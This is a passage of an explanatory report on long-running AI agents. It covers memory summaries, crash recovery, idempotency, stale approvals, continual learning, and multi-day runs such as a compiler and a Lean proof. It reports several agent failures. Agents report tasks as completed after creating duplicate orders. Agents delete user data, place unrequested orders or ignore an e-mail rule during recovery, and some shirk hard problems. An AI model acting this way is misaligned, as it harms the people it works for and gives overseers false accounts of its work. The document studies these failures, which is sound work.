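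The new harness used 2.3 times as many tokens on these tasks, but 24% fewer on a set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The manager, which maintained the record, used only 2% to 8% of the tokens, compared with 19% to 38% for the auditor. Ma and colleagues introduced the fresh contexts, the record and the auditor together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of the gain may come from catching mistakes rather than from better memory.

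### Training models to continue from a summary

Developers can also train a model to write better summaries and work from them. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has its Composer model summarize its work during reinforcement learning. The model has to finish each task from its own summary, so omitting something necessary tends to lead to failure and a lower reward.

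*AutoCompact* (2026) describes such training in more detail. The researchers first trained a coding model on examples, corrected by another model, of when to compact, what to write and how to continue. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving the task. The trained model solved more tasks at every context budget they tested. It solved fewer when the researchers ignored its requests to compact, so the gain didn't come only from more coding practice. The model also worked with a 256,000-token window, although the reinforcement learning had used sequences of only 32,000 tokens.

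Other systems condense their context before the window fills. MEM1, a research system from 2025, trains a model to rewrite a compact working state at every turn, so its context stays small however long the task becomes. MemAgent, which Salle and colleagues also describe, learns to maintain a fixed-length memory while it reads a long text.

The reward determines what a model learns to keep in its summaries. If training scores a purchasing agent only on price and delivery, the agent loses no reward when its summary omits a ban on supplier X, and it may even gain some if X is cheap. Developers would also have to penalize the agent for breaking rules, including rules that become relevant only long after someone has stated them.

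### Storage, retrieval or noticing?

Harnesses that rely on summaries alone still have a storage problem, but it is the easiest of the three problems to fix. Storing more history doesn't seem to help much on its own. Salle and colleagues tried saving the complete history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. No model scored clearly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. However, the agent's own files already contained most of what these tasks required, so the saved history had little to add.

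The evidence on retrieval is limited. Mem0's search scored within one conversation of Wu's full system, but the test involved finding facts from earlier in the same conversation, which is much easier than finding one in six years of purchasing records.

The remaining failures seem to occur mainly because agents don't recognize when stored information matters. When Wang and colleagues had the user repeat the rule about e-mail right after compaction, the agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions, even though the rule was in its context. Wu and colleagues found that their system's remaining errors were mostly unnecessary or overconfident reminders, not storage failures. This conclusion is tentative because no experiment cited here compares the three causes directly.

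Sometimes a company doesn't have to rely on the agent to notice. Every order names a supplier, so the purchasing software can refuse orders to X. Other knowledge has no such trigger. Suppose supplier B delivered late last January because it closes for stocktaking after New Year, and the agent noted this. In December B sends an e-mail promising delivery in the first week of January. A search for B's January deliveries would find the note, but nothing in the e-mail gives the agent a reason to search.

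## How a run survives crashes, long waits and a changing world

An order can take a month from the first request for quotes to delivery, though the agent may spend less than an hour working on it. No company can count on one program running that long without interruption. Machines restart for updates, hosting services shut down idle programs, and connections drop. A program with a 98% chance of running through each day without a restart has only a 55% chance of lasting 30 days. When it stops, it loses its timers, its half-finished requests and everything else in its working memory.

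Engineers therefore save the run's state in stored records and treat any one program as replaceable. In Cloudflare's guide to long-running agents, an agent exists all the time but runs only now and then.

### Durable execution, step by step

Durable execution means recording the progress of a process so that it can resume after a crash or a long wait. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, applies it to an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock, a job close to the purchasing clerk's. Temporal, a company that makes software for durable execution, explains the mechanism in its documentation. For an order of 500 hinges, it works like this:

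1. The harness asks suppliers A and B for quotes and records both replies in a log outside the program.
2. The model chooses A, and the harness records that choice too.
3. The machine crashes before the harness has asked the manager to approve the price.
4. A new copy of the program starts from the beginning. At the request for quotes, it takes the two replies from the log and sends no e-mails. At the choice of supplier, it reads "A" from the log and doesn't call the model.
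5. The program reaches the manager's approval, which has no recorded result, and carries out that step for real.

This works only if the program takes the same path the second time, so even the time of day and any random numbers must come from the log. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a language model produces a different output when a task is run again, so it might make a different choice and send the program down another path. Temporal's software treats a model call like an e-mail or a database query and reuses the recorded result, which also avoids paying for the call again.

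Cloudflare leaves more to the programmer, who decides when to save progress and what the agent should do after a restart. With either method, a step that causes a crash may cause it again on every restart. Nijkamp and colleagues added a watchdog program that restarts a crashed agent but stops trying after repeated failures. Instead of building all this themselves, companies can use the software introduced in Vercel's *Making every harness durable*, which adds crash recovery to existing harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

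### An order that may or may not exist

The harness can't record the result of an action until it receives that result. Suppose it sends the order for 500 hinges to A's ordering system, and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. The order may never have reached A, A may have accepted it but the network lost the reply, or A's system may still be processing it. The agent sees the same error in all three cases. If it sends the order again, the company may get 1,000 hinges, and if it doesn't, the company may get none.

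A unique request identifier, which engineers call an idempotency key, removes the danger of trying again:

1. Before sending the order, the harness creates an identifier, such as "purchase request 1042", and saves it in the log.
2. It sends the identifier with the order. If A's system accepts the order, it stores the identifier with its reply.
3. After the connection fails, the harness sends the same order with the same identifier, even if it has crashed and restarted in between.
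4. If A's system already has that identifier, it returns the original confirmation and creates nothing new. If it doesn't, the first order never arrived, and this one goes through.

The protection can expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the older version of the payment company's system keeps identifiers for at least 24 hours, and reusing one after it has been removed can trigger a new payment. An agent that comes back after a three-day outage should therefore check what happened to the first request before sending another.

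Every attempt at the same purchase must also use the same identifier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a retry with a new identifier looks like a new request. A model made this mistake in a small pilot reported in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). It had to label its own actions and gave repeated actions new labels, and the labels didn't detectably reduce harm. It is safer for the harness to assign the identifier, but the harness shouldn't rely only on the content of the order, because the company may want another 500 hinges next week.

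A system can prevent duplicate orders and still be unable to determine whether an order exists. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately crashed an agent system around the time of its actions. In 200 crash and replay tests, simpler versions repeated the action 117 times, and the full system never did. Xu then switched off the part that checks the outside system for the result. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, which hardly matters for an agent that places a few orders a day.

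### When the supplier's system has no identifiers

Without an identifier, an agent can try to avoid a duplicate order by checking A's list of orders before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 runs with simulated services for payments, e-mail and similar work. Six leading models almost always checked first. When only the confirmation had gone missing, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

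Li also compared services where few actions accept identifiers with otherwise identical ones where every action does. These results are for four models, one of them weaker than the rest:

| What happened to the request | Duplicates when few actions accept identifiers | Duplicates when all do |
|---|---|---|
| Service carried it out, but the confirmation got lost | 9% | 4% |
| Service carried it out after a delay | 61% | 9% |
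| Network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Li proves that a better model can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always waits ten minutes, checks the order list, and orders again if the list is empty. Without some rule like this, it would never finish the job when the first order was lost. But if A's system takes 15 minutes to process the first order, the agent sees the same empty list as it would if the order had been lost, and it creates a second order. A longer wait fails in the same way if the delay is longer than the wait.

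Waiting works if the supplier guarantees a maximum delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With identifiers that the harness attached automatically, 94% of runs gave the right result, and the average run took a minute and a half.

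If no identifier or guarantee exists, the agent should ask a person, who can phone the supplier. Li's agents usually did this when they had no way to check, and they made fewer duplicates than when they could check an outdated list. The worst option was a harness that retried automatically without telling the model, which cut the share of runs with the right result from 72% to 50%. Duplicates are also easy to miss, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one.

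Identifiers don't prevent every bad recovery. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in the simulated apps of AppWorld where an agent's code failed partway through several actions, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. They estimate that about a quarter of these recoveries did harm. Of the 30 harmful cases in their sample, 20 repeated an action, four deleted the user's data and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Identifiers based on the content of each action would have caught all the harm in at most 18 of these cases, and would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 runs. Most of the models were old or small, so the rate of harm may be lower for today's best agents.

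### Waiting and waking

Once A has confirmed the order, the agent has nothing to do for perhaps three weeks. The harness saves what the agent is waiting for and shuts the program down. On Cloudflare's service, a sleeping agent uses no computing power, so if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 use any at a given moment.

An event, such as an e-mail from A about a delay, can wake the agent. But A may never write, so the harness also needs an alarm, say for the day before the hinges are due. Some systems can't send a message when they finish a job, so the agent must wake at intervals to check. Cloudflare's example lengthens the interval from one minute to ten as the wait goes on. The same event can also arrive twice, so the harness needs to recognize an e-mail it has already handled, or the agent may answer it again.

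In their ten-day research run, Nijkamp and colleagues had the agent decide before each shutdown how long to sleep. But a session that was supposed to watch a running job ended too early, which could leave expensive computers idle until the next wake-up. They added a rule to every session's instructions, but the same problem happened again. Then they changed the harness so that such a session couldn't end, and the problem didn't recur.

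### What changed in the meantime

A perfect log can make it easier for an agent to act on old information. If the agent read A's price on 3 March and the program restarts on 20 March, the log returns the 3 March price. The program needs that price to rebuild the run, but the agent should not rely on it to place an order. After a long wait, the harness needs a new step that looks up the current price, the manager's current instructions and the agent's current permissions.

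Approvals go out of date too. Osmani warns that things may have changed slightly by the time an agent waiting for approval resumes. *Approved Too Late* (2026) reports that related work on checking actions in advance doesn't estimate how long an approval will stay valid. An agent may also write a note under a permission that someone later withdraws. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), almost no system stops such a note from being used to justify a later action.

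The harness could block the order if anything in A's record has changed, but then even a new telephone number would stop it. Or it could check only the conditions that matter: the price is no higher than the manager approved, the quote is still valid, and A isn't on the blocked list. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a test database. Checking for any change blocked 80% of the actions that followed harmless changes, while checking only the conditions blocked none of them. Both approaches stopped every unsafe action that the listed conditions covered.

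The researchers then added five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, and all five got past the condition check. In the clerk's job, for example, the production planner might have cancelled the product that needed the hinges. If nobody had listed "we still need the hinges" as a condition, the order would go through.

Checking first was no safer than not checking when a change came between the check and the action. A database can avoid this problem by checking and acting in one operation. The company can't do this with a price in A's system, but it can state the agreed price in the order, so that A has to object if the price has risen.

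### Updating the harness or the model

The harness will often be updated during a month-long run. Suppose that while the agent waits for its hinges, a programmer adds a step that checks the blocked list before any request for quotes. After the next restart, the new program tries to check the list first, but the log begins with a request for quotes, so the run stops with an error. Temporal notes in a tutorial on this problem that resetting the run to an earlier point throws away model calls the company has already paid for.

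Programmers can add a branch to the code that sends old runs down the old path. Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* explains that these branches pile up when runs last for weeks or years. It recommends keeping each run on the version where it started and using the new version for new runs. But then the old runs don't get the blocked-list check, even if that check was the reason for the update.

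A new model causes a different problem. The log still holds the old model's decisions, so the run can resume, but the new model has to continue work it didn't start. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through software repairs. The new model received either the full history or only the changed files. The table shows how much of the stronger model's advantage over the weaker one was left after the switch:

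| Switch | With full history | With files only |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger Claude model | 47% | 64% |
| Weaker to stronger GPT model | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker Claude model | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger to weaker GPT model | 79% | 53% |

A strong model taking over from a weak one did better without the weak model's history, but a weak model benefited from a strong model's history. For the Claude models, throwing the work away and starting again with the stronger model cost less than giving it the full history.

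An ordinary update may do less damage, because the old and new models are usually more alike. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) switched models only for the last turn of a conversation. On a test of following instructions, the change in scores ranged from a drop of about eight percentage points to a gain of about 13. When the test was to answer questions about a text, scores rose or fell by at most about four points, and hardly changed at all between versions of GPT-5. Neither experiment covers a purchasing agent that changes models after three weeks of correspondence. Such an agent couldn't simply start again, because its suppliers have already received its e-mails and orders.

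### Seven bottlenecks

Nijkamp and colleagues list seven bottlenecks for agents that work for days or weeks. Their ten-day run used a remedy for each:

| Bottleneck | Remedy | In the ten-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: nobody is there to prompt the agent | A clock and a stored goal | 211 wake-ups |
| Horizon: no context window holds the whole run | Short summaries for each time scale | 47 context resets |
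| State: every program ends | Files from which a new program can resume | The agent resumed from files after every reset |
| Resilience: every component fails at some point | Watchdogs and clean restarts | The watchdog caused some of the resets |
| Delegation: there is too much work for one process | Written instructions for other sessions | 438 worker sessions |
| Correctness: nobody checks each step | Rules set in advance and an independent reviewer | 30 reviews, with seven critical findings |
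| Cost: the best models are expensive | Cheaper models try first | 86% of spending on workers went to routine sessions |

All seven remedies were therefore used together in a single run, so nobody can tell which ones the agent needed. The researchers call the run an existence proof. Xu and Li provide controlled evidence on crashes and lost replies, though only with simulated services and much shorter tasks. Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that a trained component could eventually choose when the agent wakes and which model gets each piece of work, but they haven't built one. *Tracking State Footprints* lists as an open question whether a harness can save an agent's state in the middle of its reasoning.

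### Resuming a bad plan

Prakash distinguishes a durable run from a correct one. Suppose the model chose supplier A because its hinges were the cheapest, and overlooked that they had rusted in customers' kitchens the year before. The program could crash five times, resume at the right step each time, and order the hinges only once, at the approved price. The company would still have 500 bad hinges, even though every mechanism described here had worked.

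Finding an error of reasoning like this takes the review and repair methods described earlier. In the ten-day run, the independent reviewer noticed that a rule for stopping an experiment would have compared its result with a temporary dip in the control, and the agent rewrote the rule before recording the result. A restart would not have fixed the faulty rule, because it would have restored the rule along with everything else.

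## Can an agent learn a particular job over months?

A clerk stops repeating her early mistakes because a year in the job makes her better at it. An agent could still make the same mistakes in its twelfth month as in its first, even if it kept all its files, recovered from every crash and never placed the same order twice.

### What a first year teaches

Much of what she learned could go into a handbook, but nobody had written one. Every invoice needs an order number, except the courier's. The warehouse supervisor signs for deliveries, but his deputy counts them, so she asks the deputy about missing hinges. The company requires three quotes for any order above $2,000, but nobody minds if she skips them when the production line has stopped.

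She knows other things that she couldn't write down even if the manager asked, such as how to tell from an e-mail that a delivery will be late, or how hard she can push a salesman on price before he stops doing her favours. This is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but can't fully put into words.

### What the claim denies

By saying that agents can't learn on the job, Patel means that months in one job, with ordinary corrections, don't make an agent better at new cases the way they make an employee better. This claim is narrower than it sounds, because it is consistent with an agent looking up a fact it saved months earlier, picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt, or later running on a better model.

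*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of professional work, writes learning as an update:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the harness stores outside them, e is the latest experience, and U is the method that turns experience into changes. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Between those updates, an agent can change only s. The dispute is about whether changes to s can improve an agent's work the way practice improves a person's.

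### Histories and notes

The simplest way to change s is to save earlier work and put it back in the context window. If the model sees ten past orders where the manager paid extra for delivery before a Thursday, it may do the same for the eleventh. A full history can therefore carry knowledge that nobody has put into words, as long as that knowledge left traces in the text. The history takes effect at once, and the company can remove a lesson by deleting the records that contain it.

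Even a million-token window can't hold the full record of a month's purchasing work. A note such as "pay extra for delivery before a Thursday" takes up almost no space, but it contains only what its writer noticed.

### Libraries of procedures

An agent can also turn experience into procedures or programs, which the harness loads when a similar job comes up. For a disputed invoice, the first steps of a procedure might be to get the deputy's count and hold the payment. If the steps never vary, a program is better because it does the same thing every time and uses no tokens while it runs. This library can grow without filling the context window, and the company can copy it to other agents.

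In their ten-day run, Nijkamp and colleagues saw agents reuse what earlier sessions had worked out. Training a large model on one machine took 958 seconds per step, and three worker sessions had failed to speed it up. The main agent then wrote six ranked hypotheses and sent a worker new directions every half hour, until a step took 180 seconds. Cheaper sessions got the recipe that came out of this in their instructions and could use it without help from the stronger model. Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation rather than learning, and argue that any method that updates a model's weights should have to beat it.

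A library can also preserve a wrong conclusion. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent added a rule to its own prompt that forbade many others, including one that would have worked. The original record would have shown that the agent had tried only one combination.

New instructions can displace old ones too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight learning methods, mostly on the small model Qwen3-8B. One method repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it then tuned the same prompt for biology.

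### How much agents improve with experience

To measure learning, researchers need to compare an agent that has experience with the same agent starting fresh. Li and colleagues did this with 20 text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played most games five times and the hardest five games ten times, in three separate trials. The table shows the average score and the improvement from the first two or three rounds to the last two or three:

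| What the agent kept between rounds | Claude Opus 5: average | Improvement | Kimi K3: average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6 | −5.1 | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Full histories | 48.2 | +11.4 | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Short lessons from each round | 48.8 | +11.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 |
| A bank of reasoning lessons | 45.3 | +12.3 | 40.1 | +8.3 |
| A rewritten prompt and a helper program | 51.3 | +9.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 |
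| Workflows from successful rounds | 37.8 | +0.7 | 37.0 | +4.8 |
| Whatever it chose to keep, in a coding harness | 53.8 | +21.3 | 50.2 | +17.1 |

Experience clearly helped, and plain histories did about as well as most of the elaborate methods. The library of workflows did worst of the six, perhaps because it ignored failed rounds, and most of a beginner's rounds fail. The coding harness did best, but it also let the model run calculations and check its plans during a round, so memory alone doesn't explain its lead.

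These agents learned about as well as good students. Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each game and used the best player's record. Those players' top scores averaged 84.3, against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Choosing the best of so many people raises the human score, and across all rounds those players averaged only 53.5, compared with 62.3 for the agent. But people recovered better from setbacks. After a worse round, the top three players set a personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which more often repeated a strategy that had partly worked.

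A job also requires applying old lessons to new cases, such as a supplier the clerk has never dealt with. When the rules stayed the same but the characters or layout changed each round, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as it did without those changes, while Opus 5 slowed by only about a seventh. In one office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

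*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to a job, in six fields including programming, sales forecasting and database queries. In the database test, an agent answers 40 questions about unfamiliar data with odd conventions, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused.

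Suppose an agent needs 12 queries per question when it starts fresh and 6 when it remembers earlier questions. Its score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is half of the possible increase of 0.8, so its normalized gain is 50%. Across the six fields, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window had the highest normalized gain, 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and a system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6%. The playbook system was also the most expensive, at $62.80 per run. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists Sonnet 4.6 with its full history at $30.43, about half as much.

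Halfway through the database test, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the clerk's job, an agent might keep following the old manager's preferences after a new manager arrives.

Memory can even make an agent worse. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compared several memory methods on five benchmarks and found that some scored below an agent with no memory. A likely reason is that these methods retrieved past cases that resembled the new one but didn't help with it.

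*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic tasks. Professionals wrote its 120 sequences of five assignments, which cover 89 roles. In one sequence, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes that a design is missing, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, and later adapts the fixes and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It completed 28 of the 120 sequences.

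Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. Of the later assignments it reached, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, although these had more criteria to meet. It may have been learning, or the sequences still running may have been the easier ones. Only a comparison with an agent that had lost its memory could distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers didn't run one.

Newer models seem to make better use of their notes. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* describes a comparison in which Sonnet 4.6 saved notes about its failures but rarely consulted them. Opus 4.7 built a reference document but verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 investigated its failures, turned its findings into rules, applied those rules to later tasks, and verified up to 73% of its answers.

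These results show that agents can learn at least something from experience. But none of the experiments lasted months, and in most of them the agent got a clear score after each attempt, which the clerk doesn't get after choosing a supplier.

### Changing the weights

The remaining option is to train the model on its own work. A developer collects examples, such as draft orders and the manager's corrections, and adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce the corrected versions. The model then needs no reminder in its prompt. Because training changes behaviour directly, it can also, in principle, teach habits that nobody could write down.

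Training a model on new work can damage its old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same weights for every task, so an adjustment that improves how it handles purchase orders may also change how it reads contracts. Researchers described the problem in neural networks in 1989.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a small Qwen3 model could still use earlier facts after learning new ones. They trained it on 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions that required using the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%. The original model scored 91% when given the relevant fact in its prompt, though on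 a broader set of questions and with more lenient grading.

How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how it was taught later ones. In a second experiment, it learned one fact and then ten others. It correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact if the later facts were taught by repetition, and 44% to 48% if they were taught with varied examples. The way the first fact was taught made no clear difference. An employer could therefore train an agent well and lose the benefit months later by teaching it new facts through repetition.

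No method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* handled every kind of change. One method, which trained the model to stay close to its own earlier answers, added skills in new fields without losing old ones. But when only some facts changed, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning worked best for changed facts but did poorly when rewards were noisy. The clerk's job involves new tasks, changing facts and noisy feedback all at once.

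Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into new training, a method called rehearsal. *CLaaS* (2026) does this with experience the model has gathered since deployment. It also cites evidence that forgetting is worse in larger models, and that training only a small set of added weights, instead of all the model's weights, reduces forgetting.

Some researchers think a solution is close. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes an interview in which Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he has also co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the problem might not be "as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The weight-update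 experiments described here don't confirm that a solution is close, but they used small open models, and the largest laboratories may have better unpublished methods.

### Are good notes and new models enough?

Agents may not need to change their weights while they work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job. After a year, the purchasing agent would have a thorough handbook and a searchable record of every past order. It would also get a better model every few months, which could make better use of both.

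This argument is strong for everything the clerk could have put in the handbook. An agent can save the courier's exception the first time someone mentions it, while a new employee might need three reminders. New models also help, if the progress from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5 is typical.

There is weaker evidence that an agent could learn the clerk's sense of when a delivery date won't hold. The closest test is in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, where models had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains only a faint signal, so a model has to combine evidence from many reports, as the clerk does with e-mails. The models learned from one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. The methods that rewrote instructions produced generic advice about financial analysis, and their accuracy on later years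 fell. The method that kept the model close to its earlier answers reached about 62% on later years but stayed near 50% on past years, no better than a coin toss, so some of the gain on later years may be luck.

That experiment didn't test the argument for long contexts, because nobody gave a strong model all the old reports at once. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a test that comes closer, with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of behaviour. But each task supplies its own context, so the test doesn't show whether a model gets better at a job over a year.

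One clerk's inbox may also contain too little evidence. Suppose a fifth of all deliveries arrive late, but two-fifths do when the supplier has written "should be fine". If the agent sees this phrase 20 times in a year, about eight of those deliveries will be late instead of four. But eight or more would also be late about 3% of the time if the phrase meant nothing, so an agent that checked 50 meaningless phrases would find one or two that seemed to predict late deliveries. The clerk sees just as few cases, but she has other evidence, such as hearing the salesman hesitate on the telephone or knowing that his driver has just quit.

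A new model could learn from thousands of companies what an unreliable promise usually looks like, but not that one particular salesman always sounds vague and always delivers on time. That evidence exists only in his employer's records, so the agent has to find it there or the company has to train a model on those records.

### Training a model for each employer

Training on those records would create practical problems even if catastrophic forgetting were solved. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals apply only to the exact set of weights that was assessed. If the purchasing agent got new weights every week, the company would have 52 versions to test in a year. In the earlier example, the agent costs as much as the clerk when the manager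 spends nine hours a week on it. Spending two hours checking each new version would use more than a fifth of that time.

The records also contain prices, contracts and complaints about named people. The provider would need permission to train on them and would have to prevent other customers from using the resulting model. Removing a secret from a model after training is difficult. O'Neill and colleagues studied a model trained by repetition, looking at facts it could no longer answer any questions about. Training had made the model assign a higher probability to statements of these facts, and typically 69% of that increase remained. A model that can't answer questions about a confidential price can therefore still contain traces of it.

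Bad lessons are hard to remove for the same reason. Suppose the manager is busy for a month and approves every order without reading it. An agent that learns from his approvals might conclude that careless orders are fine. Someone could delete that conclusion if the agent had written it in its notes. But if training had put it in the weights, the company could restore last month's version and would also lose everything useful the agent had learned since.

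A company with eighty employees may not be able to afford repeated training. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) suggests smaller, specialized models for such organizations, though these may be worse at the rest of the job. When the provider releases a stronger model, the company's training doesn't transfer to it automatically. The company would have to repeat the training and the tests, but it could give the new model the agent's old notes the same day.

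## What agents have done in runs of days, weeks and simulated years

Most of the experiments described so far test one ability at a time, such as remembering a rule or recovering from a crash, but a long run requires all of them at once. Several companies and research groups have let agents work for days or weeks, or run simulated businesses for a simulated year or more. Some runs had a definite end, such as a finished program or proof, while others required the agent to keep a business going. Agents seem to do much better on the first kind, though people have judged the two kinds by different standards.

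### A browser and a compiler

In January 2026 Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that they worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and nobody intervened during the week, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*. Cursor hasn't disclosed the cost in dollars, but Lin says the agents used trillions of tokens, or on the order of a million per line.

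Coordinating the agents was harder than keeping them running. Cursor first gave them equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before editing. Some failed to release the lock, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks, but the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The version that worked had planner agents that created tasks and worker agents that completed them. After each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh.

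Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works". Goldman describes it as buggy and incomplete. The independent researcher Simon Willison, whose notes appear in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), saw it render Google's homepage mostly correctly, but with unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Public test suites measure how well a browser follows web standards, but Lin gives no results from them. The judge agent was also a language model, so the published account contains little independent evidence of the browser's quality.

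In a second project, Cursor's agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own product from one software framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful human review.

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini gave agents a task with much better tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

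InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a project that still needed some human intervention. Carlini left the programming to the agents but put most of his own effort into their tests and working environment. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added a system that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

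He also had to rescue the work on Linux. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test. But Linux was one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler, for comparison:

1. The test program compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the bug lay outside that selection.
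3. If it didn't, the program handed some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down where the bug was.

Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files.

The compiler still has serious weaknesses. Even with every optimization turned on, the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's with every optimization turned off. It also uses GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents couldn't make their own version of that part small enough. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

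### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had taken 11 days to write the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents used Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

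The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic's team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, helped to build. It divides the proof into cards, one for each theorem, and works roughly like this:

1. An agent posts the statement of a theorem that the project needs.
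2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true before anyone tries to prove it.
3. An agent proves the theorem, often by assuming several smaller statements, which become new cards. Lean checks the proof.
4. Once all the smaller statements have proofs, the platform marks the larger theorem as proved.

The platform therefore always showed what remained to be done, so no agent had to remember the whole plan. When an agent proved the last open statement on the eleventh day, the rest of the tree was complete within seconds, including Fermat's theorem. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

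The agents' reviews of one another mattered because Lean rejects bad proofs without showing whether the statement itself is false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false statement that passed one review on the last day. A second agent caught it by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. The agents were also poor at predicting how long their work would take. One step they had estimated at "weeks" took two hours and 16 minutes.

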